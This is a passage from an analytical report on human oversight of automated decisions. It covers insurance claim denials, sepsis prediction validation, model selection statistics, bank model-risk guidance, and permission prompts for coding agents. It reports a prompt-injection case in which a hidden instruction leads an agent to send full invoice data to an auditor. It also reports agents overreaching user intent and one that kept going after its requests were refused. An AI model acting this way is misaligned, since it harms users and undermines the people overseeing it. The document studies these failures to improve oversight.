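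Whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions is still in dispute. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that question for later and ordered UnitedHealth to hand over more documents (*Order*, 2026). These concern whether the tool's designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators. UnitedHealth doesn't have to reveal the source code.

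The judge also ordered UnitedHealth to disclose who sat on its internal AI Review Board and how the board oversaw nH Predict. These disclosures could show whether anyone inside the company had the power to halt the tool. A board that only received reports would be a much weaker safeguard than one that could switch the tool off.

On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for disclosing experts to 14 October (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The court had not yet certified a class when the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered reviewed the case after the summer in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. The central allegation remains unproven.

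### What appeals can and can't reveal

The "90% error rate" that social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. They allege that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 were wrong, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

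Official figures have the same gap. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the US health department's Office of Inspector General, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the review refused 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those, or about 17% of all refusals. Nobody appealed the remaining 82%, so the share of refusals that would have been reversed on appeal could be anywhere from 17% to 99%.

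For refusals by naviHealth, the reversal rate on appeal was 97%. This isn't the error rate of nH Predict, because the figure concerns admission to a facility, not the length of a stay, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023. But the rate is high enough that an insurer should want to check the refusals nobody appealed, which it could do by having outside doctors review a random sample.

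Even a successful appeal can be decided too late. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her nursing home a few days after the date an algorithm had predicted. She lost two appeals. In November a judge ruled that the insurer should pay in full, but she had already gone home with a bill of almost $40,000. Many patients couldn't risk a bill that size and would have had to leave much earlier.

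Gloria Bent won two appeals in July 2022 against naviHealth's attempts to stop paying for her husband's care. The company issued a third refusal a few days after the second appeal, and she lost her appeal of that one. An appeal offers little protection if the company can refuse again within days. One remedy would be to require the company to show that the patient's condition has changed before it refuses again.

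### Speaking for users when an AI drafts the design

A design can harm people before anyone decides an individual case. Suppose an insurer asks an AI system to draft the web pages that patients see when their claims are refused. The first page has a large "Pay now" button. The appeal form is three pages later and requires the patient to upload a medical record. A developer confirms that the code works, and a lawyer confirms that the pages mention the right to appeal. Both have done their jobs, but an 85-year-old with her arm in a sling may give up before she reaches the form.

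Several people on a design team could claim to speak for the patient. The product manager knows what customers have asked for, but also has a launch date to meet. A tester may see the problem but, like the nurse who tested the infusion pump, lack the power to delay the release. Having another AI system play a confused patient might be an easy way to add to the list of harms, but it wouldn't show the team what happens to real patients.

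The company should instead name a user advocate, who spends time with the people affected, sets the thresholds before the AI produces a draft, and can hold the design back until it meets them. The advocate's pay shouldn't depend on the launch date or on savings, or the advocate will face the same conflict that naviHealth's coordinators described. A product may also need more than one advocate. On the infusion pump, a nurse can speak for nurses, but someone with clinical authority has to speak for patients. Their thresholds might look like this:

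| Who could be harmed | Harm | Threshold | Who may stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Receives ten times the right dose | The screen accepts one such dose, in testing or in use | Clinical safety lead |
| Patient | Treatment stops because the screen locks | Two reports from hospitals in a month | Clinical safety lead |
| Nurse | Can't correct a wrong entry quickly | More than 1 in 20 nurses in a trial take over 30 seconds | Nurse advocate |

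### The objection that "protect users" is vague

An instruction to "protect users" doesn't specify which users or how much protection they should get, and even one patient's interests can conflict. An employee told only to protect Frances Walter wouldn't know what to do on the 17th day, because a longer stay in a nursing home isn't always better. One former naviHealth coordinator supported using the algorithm because patients generally want to go home and are less likely to catch an infection there. Nursing homes have also made money for decades by keeping patients longer than necessary.

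Thresholds make the instruction specific enough to check. An insurer could promise to stop automatic refusals if outside doctors reverse more than 10 out of 200 refusals chosen at random each month. An auditor can check whether the insurer drew the sample, how many refusals the doctors reversed and whether the automatic refusals stopped. Someone still has to choose the limit, and so decide how much harm to accept in return for the savings, but they have to choose it openly, so a patients' group can argue for a lower limit, such as five.

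A target has to measure the right thing as well as be precise. The reported 1% target at naviHealth was easy to check, but it measured agreement with a prediction, not harm to patients. Samples also miss rare harms. If doctors checked 200 refusals and found none wrong, the true error rate could still be about 1.5%, or some 4,500 wrong refusals in two months at Cigna's reported volume. For rare and serious harms, the company also needs to act on complaints, and it may have to stop the system after a single confirmed case.

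Thresholds also require somebody with the power to act on them. The Inspector General recommended that the agency in charge of Medicare fix whatever was causing so many reversals, and the agency neither explicitly agreed nor disagreed. Inside a company, an auditor can ask who may halt the system, when that person last did so or practised it, and whose permission they needed. Someone who needs permission from the executive whose budget benefits from the refusals doesn't have the power to halt the system.

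## Choosing the model and deciding when to replace it

Whoever chooses an AI system also decides, often without realising it, which mistakes its reviewers will have to catch. Suppose the infusion pump maker is comparing two AI models that write code. One often produces screens that crash as soon as they load. The other produces screens that run smoothly but occasionally lack the check on the maximum dose. The developer who reviews the code would notice a crash within a minute but might never notice a missing check. The second model is therefore much more dangerous to patients, even though a human is in the loop with both. The term "human in the loop" covers only the developer's review, not the choice of model.

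### Epic's sepsis model

Researchers have measured how much this choice matters in American hospitals. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, with a doctor or nurse deciding what to do about each alert.

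*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's model with the outcomes of 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's "area under the curve" was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. This means that if someone picked one patient with sepsis and one without at random, the model would give the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

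At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis. According to the passages that Fierce Healthcare quotes from the study, the model also raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients, and only 12% of the alerts were correct. In 1,000 stays, there would be roughly 70 cases of sepsis, of which the model would flag 23 and miss 47, and about 158 false alarms. Even a doctor who handled every alert perfectly would have had no help from the model with the 47 missed cases. Doctors also learned little from the alerts, because only 7% of the patients with sepsis, or about five in those 1,000 stays, were caught by the model and missed by clinicians.

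The dispute with Epic was partly about definitions. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. So a developer's figure can be accurate but of little use to a hospital that defines sepsis differently. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under the curve in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which is fairly good.

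Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using records of its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, but how well it did depended on the site:

| Health system | Area under the curve | Score at which staff would catch 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis |
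|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed far more cases than necessary. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, yet a larger share of its alerts there were false than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among MetroHealth's patients. A buyer who looked only at the area under the curve would not have predicted this. The figures also exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because sepsis developed within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals not to use the scores at that stage.

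In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original. Some of those that kept the original may have had good reasons, such as the work needed to adjust the new version. But keeping an old model is also a choice, and somebody at each of those organisations should be able to explain it.

### A procedure for choosing

The pump maker could make its own choice in five steps:

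1. Define acceptance tests on the company's own tasks. It might take 100 past requests for dosing screens, including some that went badly, and set the pass mark before anyone sees a result.
2. Have someone other than the sponsor run the tests. The sponsor is the person who wants the model, such as a product manager with a launch date, and will be tempted to excuse its failures.
3. Record known weaknesses. If the model sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms, the developer who reviews its code needs to know to check the units.
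4. Name who approves the model, and for what. The approval should cover one version and one use, so that nobody takes permission to write dosing code as permission to write alarm code.
5. Test again when the vendor changes the model, or when the company wants to use it for something new.

The pass mark needs a separate limit for dangerous failures. A model that passes 97 of 100 tests but leaves out the dose limit in the other three is worse than one that passes 95 and misplaces a button in the other five. Even a model with no dangerous failures in 100 tests could have a true dangerous-failure rate of about 3%.

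Trying a model on live work before anyone relies on it also helps. At the four health systems, the old model kept scoring patients in the background after the new one took over the alerts, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. A buyer can do the reverse and run the new model in the background for a month while staff keep using the old one.

### Is 97 out of 100 better than 95?

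Suppose the bank tests two models for its server agent on 100 tasks each. Model A succeeds 95 times and model B 97 times. The sponsor of model B will probably say that model B won.

The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one test to another, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.97 × 0.03 / 100) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about 5.4 points. B did 2 points better than A in the test, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from B being 7.4 points better to A being 3.4 points better, so the test doesn't show which model is better.

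The bank would need about 740 trials of each model to bring the margin down to 2 points. Even then, if B really is 2 points better, the measured difference would fall below the margin about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, the bank would need about 1,500 trials of each model.

Giving both models the same tasks can reduce this number, since only tasks that one model passes and the other fails help to separate them. In the best case for B, it fails three of the five tasks that A fails and passes everything else, so only two tasks separate them, both in B's favour. If the models were equally good, two such tasks would still favour the same model half the time. Six such tasks, all in B's favour, would be fairly convincing, because chance alone would make all six favour the same model only about 3% of the time. With a 2-point difference, the bank would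 expect to need about 300 shared tasks to find six. It would need more if A sometimes passed tasks that B failed.

These have to be different tasks. Running ten tasks ten times each shows how consistent a model is on those ten, but gives much less evidence of how it will do on a new task.

Most companies won't write 1,500 tests, and they don't have to. If two models are this close, the bank can reasonably choose the one whose failures its engineers are more likely to notice, or the one whose vendor gives better notice of changes. Likewise, if a model's score falls from 97 to 95 after an update, the bank can't tell from those scores whether the model got worse. It should read the five failures before deciding whether to replace it.

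### What public scores leave out

A public benchmark, a shared set of tests on which developers report their models' scores, can provide more trials with little effort. SWE-bench Verified, which was a standard benchmark for coding, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Even with that many tasks, the difference between two models that score around 80% has a margin of about 5 points, assuming their results are independent.

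OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that people stop relying on the benchmark, which the company had created. OpenAI had examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and some of the remaining failures were working solutions that the tests had rejected.

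The benchmark was also contaminated, meaning that its tasks and solutions had got into models' training data. A model can then pass by reproducing those solutions, which won't help it with the pump maker's code. A company therefore has good reason to keep its own acceptance tests private.

OpenAI suggested replacing SWE-bench Verified with another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that one too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI has some interest in finding tests that unfairly lower its models' scores, but it also reported contamination, which would have raised them. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

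Public scores can still help a company draw up a shortlist. A model that fails most ordinary coding tasks probably isn't worth testing on dosing screens. But a gap of a few points is no basis for choosing between two shortlisted models, and neither benchmark was designed to test whether a screen lets a nurse enter ten times the safe dose.

### Named roles in banking

Banks have assigned this task to named people for years, because a bad model can lose them a lot of money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "model risk", known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies, joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it with the guidance attached to the Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance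 for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old guidance, so its vocabulary will probably survive in their internal policies.

For a statistical model that predicts which borrowers will default, a bank might divide the work like this:

| Role | What this person does | A failure that others could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Answers for the model in use, makes sure that it has been through validation and approval, and reports changes | The bank uses a version that nobody approved. |
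| Developer | Builds and tests the model, and writes down its purpose and assumptions | Nobody recorded that the data came only from years of growth. |
| Independent validator | Looks for errors and limits, and gets them fixed | The validator tested only the developer's own examples. |
| User | Applies the model within its purpose and reports odd results | A loan officer uses it for small businesses, though the developer built it for mortgages. |

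CIMCON's *What is SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management?* quotes the owner's duties from the 2011 guidance. The current guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has no "owner" role. It advises banks to set out who is responsible for each key activity during a model's life, and to watch for conflicts of interest, such as those between the groups that develop and validate models. Internal auditors check whether these arrangements work, and generally don't repeat the validation.

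Both versions rely on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis of a model by people who can get it changed. In 2011 the Federal Reserve said that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. The 2026 text similarly requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. Someone can be a human in the loop without meeting these conditions. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch has the wrong incentives, a lawyer who has never built a model may lack the competence, and a skilled junior analyst whose reports nobody reads has no influence.

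The agencies expect validation before a model's first use, but they allow exceptions, for example when the business need is urgent. The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This seems more honest than rushing a validation that everyone then treats as complete.

The guidance has two weaknesses as a precedent for AI agents. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains are new and changing quickly. The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them. The guidance therefore doesn't cover the bank's server agent. The bank can still use the same roles for it, and arguably has more reason to, since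 an agent can delete the files as well as recommend deleting them.

In November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its examiners review generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that a bank may document a system's purpose in testable terms before deployment and again after a material change. The OCC also envisions an inventory that links each use to its owner and provider. If the bank followed this advice, anyone could look up who had chosen the server agent's model.

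### When the vendor controls the model

These decisions are harder when a vendor owns the model. The vendor may keep the code, training data and test results secret, and may change the model without changing its name. The person who approved the model in March could then be responsible in June for a version that nobody at their own company has tested.

One response is to give more of the task to the vendor. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, said in a speech reported in ABA Banking Journal (*Hsu*, 2024) that most of the responsibility for faulty AI fell on its users rather than its providers. He suggested sharing it as in cloud computing, where the division of work between customer and provider depends on the service the customer buys. That makes sense for the parts only the vendor can do, such as disclosing known faults and announcing changes. But the vendor doesn't know which folder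 on the bank's server holds the only copy of a file, so it can't decide whether the model is good enough for that server.

The decision to use a model should therefore stay with a named person at the deployer. That person can evaluate a model without knowing the vendor's secrets. The Michigan researchers evaluated a proprietary model by comparing its scores with what happened to patients. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, banks should likewise validate vendors' models even when they can't see the code, and they may use outside parties to do so.

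A small clinic couldn't repeat the Michigan study, which needed tens of thousands of hospital stays. Several clinics could split the cost of one validation, but each would still have to check its own threshold and count its own false alarms, because these differed so much between the four health systems.

Some evidence has to come through the contract with the vendor. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* lists questions the OCC encourages banks to consider, including whether vendors must give advance notice of material changes and whether the bank has sufficient rights to monitor, test, restrict or terminate the system. A contract could give the bank 30 days to run its acceptance tests on a new version and let it keep using the old one until the tests are finished. The bank should also rerun a few of the tests every week, in case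 the vendor changes something without notice.

The vendor may not control the model either, because many software companies build their products on models from other developers. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* warns that a bank may depend on such a developer without knowing it or having a contract with the developer. The bank is still accountable to its regulators, so it should ask the vendor which model the product uses and require notice when that model changes.

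A small customer may get none of these terms. Its approver can still reject the product, or limit it to work where a mistake is easy to see and undo. If the vendor of the bank's agent offers neither notice nor a chance to test, the approver could let the agent report which folders are filling up and have an engineer delete files.

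## Verifying plans and approving actions

After a company chooses a model, someone has to check what the model does. "Verifying plans", the fourth of the five tasks, is a loose name for three checks. A person can judge an agent's plan before the work starts, approve single actions during the work, or review the result afterwards. These checks catch different mistakes, so a manager who tells an engineer to "verify what the agent does" also has to say which checks to carry out.

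### What each check can catch

Suppose the bank's engineer asks the agent to move old reports to cheaper storage. The agent plans to copy the reports and then delete the originals. If the engineer reads the plan, she may notice that it has no step for comparing the copies with the originals, and she can add one with a single sentence. Checking a plan is a good way to find a misunderstood goal, a poor method or a missing safeguard, and these are easy to correct because nothing has happened yet. But the engineer can't tell from the plan whether the agent will follow it. She also can't judge details that the plan leaves out, such as which folders the agent counts as "old reports".

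An action check, usually a permission prompt, shows her some of those details. She sees the command that would delete a particular folder, and if it is the wrong folder, she can refuse before the bank loses anything. If an agent has departed from its plan, this is the only one of the three checks that lets her stop it before it does damage.

Approval only works as a safeguard if the user can understand the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and lists problems with user review as a contributing cause in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt lacked enough information, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run setup.py looks like a routine installation, but anyone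 who approves it permits whatever code the file contains.

The engineer can also wait until the agent has finished and then check whether the reports are in the new storage. A result check can reveal a fault whatever its cause, even one that nobody anticipated. But if the copies are corrupt and the agent has already deleted the originals, she finds out too late. Some damage also leaves no trace in the result. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent can expose secrets by reading a file, even if the code it delivers looks normal.

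Checking results therefore protects people better in design than in operations. The infusion pump maker can test a finished screen before any nurse uses it, so it can catch a flaw before anyone is harmed. When the bank's agent works on a live server, its actions may already have caused harm by the time someone checks the result.

A harmful action can also get past all three checks. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file named report.csv, which it then asks to send. The plan is sound, and the approval prompt shows a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name. Anyone who reviews the result will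 find the rows only after the auditor has received them. The user could have prevented this by opening the file before approving the email, which would be a result check on one step, just before an irreversible action.

### How developers check their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and identified four forms of oversight. Before handing over a task, developers restricted what the agent could do, for example by listing things it must never delete. They then planned the work with the agent, often splitting it into small pieces. They could watch the agent while it worked, but rarely did. They talked most about the fourth form, reviewing the finished work.

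The developers found the agent's code hard to review, partly because they hadn't written it. Whenever they asked the agent to fix something, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed other parts. So they took shortcuts, such as treating the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent had done. One developer looked at the plan, objected to anything that seemed wrong and didn't care what the agent did in between.

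This shortcut checks the plan instead of the result, so it fails whenever the agent departs from the plan. The developers had reason to expect such departures. One developer who relied on plans also complained that an agent could make an important technical decision and forget it hours later.

Another shortcut was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This is more defensible because tests at least run the code, but they can only find the faults that someone thought to test for. One developer argued that people must review the tests and take full responsibility for them. Developers also skimmed the agent's output and explanations. Worryingly, they tended to trust the agent, and so checked its work least, when they were using unfamiliar tools.

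Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks. The interviews also can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Some developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line of code for serious work, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked.

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues reported how 203 developers check the code their agents write and the actions those agents take. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, but 64 of those 105 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. People who check an agent's results carefully may therefore still approve its actions without close review.

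The 61% is less alarming than it sounds because Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action. The figure includes, for example, a developer who closely reviews every deletion but lets the agent use the internet freely. Letting agents read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, as 21% of respondents often do, is harder to defend.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make people more careful. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For six of the seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems, such as those whose failure could injure someone, also reported approving actions without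 close review more often than other developers. A survey can't show what causes these differences, but they give the infusion pump maker no reason to assume that its developers will be careful because the product is dangerous.

Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were less likely to approve four of the action types without close review, including destructive commands. Only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so many of the others may have no way to find out later what they approved.

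Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, looked more closely at permission prompts. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

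Many of them seemed to direct their attention sensibly, since 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But deadlines could prevent careful checking. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and not reading any of it.

Another interviewee refused several of the agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach still respected the refusals. Someone who refuses an action may therefore need to rule out the aim behind it as well. If the bank's engineer refuses to let the agent delete old backups, she should also tell it not to move or compress them.

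All three studies rely on what developers say about themselves. They can't tell a manager how often a reviewer would notice a harmful command.

### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

People who see many permission prompts tend to pay less attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and its auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. Anthropic was justifying a change to its product, so it had an interest in showing that the old prompts worked badly.

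Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which alone doesn't prove that they are inattentive. Suppose 10 of 2,000 proposed actions are harmful. A reviewer could reach 97% by refusing those 10 and another 50 that look doubtful, or by refusing 60 at random and probably catching none of the harmful ones. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. The 97% figure also leaves out actions for which users had already turned the prompts off, and Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

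Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. This suggests that people engage more with plans, which they can read as a whole and see less often. But rejecting a plan is also an easy way to ask for a better one. Most of the rejections may come from developers who wanted a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that people notice dangerous steps in plans.

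Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because it measured a detection rate, the share of real errors that a reviewer catches. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

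Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command they were asked to approve. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the check had allowed.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the commands at random, and the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue within a session can't fully explain the misses, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, or may not have cared much about files that weren't theirs.

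The artificial setting could make people look worse than they are, because testers have no database to lose. An engineer might stop at a command aimed at her own employer's records. But most of the prompts were harmless, as in ordinary work, and the testers didn't know a dangerous one was coming.

People did much better in an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent. Six of the 12 broke a restriction that the user had set. The volunteers used one of four prompts, with 20 people for each:

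| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to a statement of the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

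Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganising that information may also have helped, but the adjusted difference between the last two prompts was uncertain, ranging from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The volunteers found the two fuller prompts more demanding than the short description. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

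Even with the shortest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's test. In Yan's experiment on everyday tasks, people who had to approve each action blocked about 60% of the overreach. The experiments differ in too many ways to show why, but one likely reason is that bad requests were common in the two smaller studies. Half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe and seven of the 18 in Yan's experiment went too far, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a whole session. A company therefore can't look up a single detection rate for human reviewers, because the rate depends on the prompt, the workload and how rare the errors are.

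### Counting the errors that get through

A simple formula shows why the detection rate matters so much. If an agent takes N actions, a share p of them are harmful, and the reviewer's detection rate is d, then

missed errors = N × p × (1 − d).

Suppose the bank's agent proposes 2,000 actions and 0.5% of them are harmful, which makes 10. With the 13.6% detection rate from Anthropic's test, the expected number of missed errors is

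2,000 × 0.005 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 8.6.

With the automated check's 89%, it is

2,000 × 0.005 × (1 − 0.89) = 1.1.

In the first case, a human in the loop decides on all 2,000 actions, yet nearly nine of the ten harmful ones go ahead. The 0.5% rate of harmful actions is an assumption, but the comparison doesn't depend on it. If only one action in 2,000 were harmful, the reviewer would still miss it about 86% of the time.

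Reading the 2,000 actions more carefully, at 30 seconds each, would take the engineer 16 hours and 40 minutes. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At 100 a day, careful reading would take 50 minutes of every working day, even if the engineer never had to look anything up.

Under the formula, the bank can also halve the missed errors without requiring more of the engineer if it halves the number of harmful actions the agent can take, for example by tightening the agent's access.

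The formula gives losing a temporary file the same weight as losing the only copy of the customer records, because each counts as one missed error. The bank should calculate the figures separately for actions it can undo and actions it can't.

### When to check fewer actions more carefully

If 2,000 careful checks take too long, checking fewer actions and spending more time on each doesn't always work.

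Compare a quick check of every action with a careful check of only some. Call the detection rates d₁ for the quick check and d₂ for the careful one, and let s be the share of all harmful actions that end up in the group chosen for careful checking. The quick check catches N × p × d₁ harmful actions. The careful check catches N × p × s × d₂. The careful check is therefore better if

s × d₂ > d₁, or s > d₁ / d₂.

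The experiment by Hossain and colleagues provides rough numbers. People took 16.3 seconds and refused 45.0% of unsafe requests with the short description, compared with 33.2 seconds and 75.8% with the linked evidence. So s has to exceed 0.450 / 0.758, or about 59%.

Quick checks of all 2,000 actions would take about nine hours and catch 4.5 of the 10 harmful ones. In the same time, the engineer could carefully check about 980 actions. If she picked them at random, they would include only about 49% of the harmful actions, and she would catch 3.7. She would catch fewer this way because a careful check takes twice as long as a quick one but is less than twice as likely to catch a harmful action.

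The result changes if the bank can sort the actions first. Suppose the 980 include every action that deletes, sends or changes something important, and that nine of the 10 harmful actions are among them. The engineer would then catch 6.8 harmful actions, 50% more than with the quick checks, for the same amount of work.

Sorting helps even more if very few actions can do lasting damage. If only 200 of the 2,000 actions affect something the bank couldn't restore, the engineer could spend five minutes on each of those in the 16 hours and 40 minutes it would take to check all 2,000 for 30 seconds each. In five minutes she could open the folder, find out whether another copy exists and ask a colleague. Some errors would get through among the other 1,800 actions, but the bank could repair them. Salerno and colleagues similarly suggest that prompts should show whether and how someone can reverse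 an action.

Someone has to do the sorting well. For instance, a rule that lets every "read" command through would also let an agent read a file of passwords.

Fatigue is another reason to check less, because each unnecessary prompt could make the engineer less likely to notice a harmful action later. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 actions chosen to be hard to judge. The reviewer made no mistakes for the first 50 reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When an automated guard sent every action to this reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when it sent only the riskiest 72% of actions.

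The simulation involved no people, and its result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. It shows that more checking can make a system less safe, but it does not establish how many prompts are too many. Fewer prompts also do not guarantee more attention. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance saw fewer prompts than those who approved every action, yet they approved a larger share of the overreaching actions they were shown.

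### Should an automated check replace the person?

If, as in Anthropic's figures, software catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 14%, the bank might even do better to take the engineer out of the loop.

On these figures, having a person approve every action would add almost nothing to the automated check. The check alone would have stopped 89.0% of the 1,053 commands, and the check and the testers together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers caught only about 5% of the commands that the check missed.

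There is good reason to doubt that the automated check would do as well in real use, though, because the test used clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports a harder test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The automated check missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

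In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the automated check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed code change without meaning it to overwrite the project's shared history. The software has to infer from the conversation what the user meant by "clean up", which the user already knows.

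Yan's experiment shows the opposite problem, in which software that blocks every unrequested action also blocks some that people want. If the study's AI model had blocked all the overreach instead of referring it to people, it would have stopped the assistant from phoning the airport to confirm a flight, a call that 84% of those people approved.

Anthropic's comparison also sets a low standard for human review, because it measured people clicking through prompts rather than a trained engineer with five minutes and access to the files. In its earlier post, Anthropic conceded that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. Nobody has yet shown how such a reviewer would perform on the same commands. Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But it looked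 only at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, users had chosen their own mode, and another AI model graded the harm.

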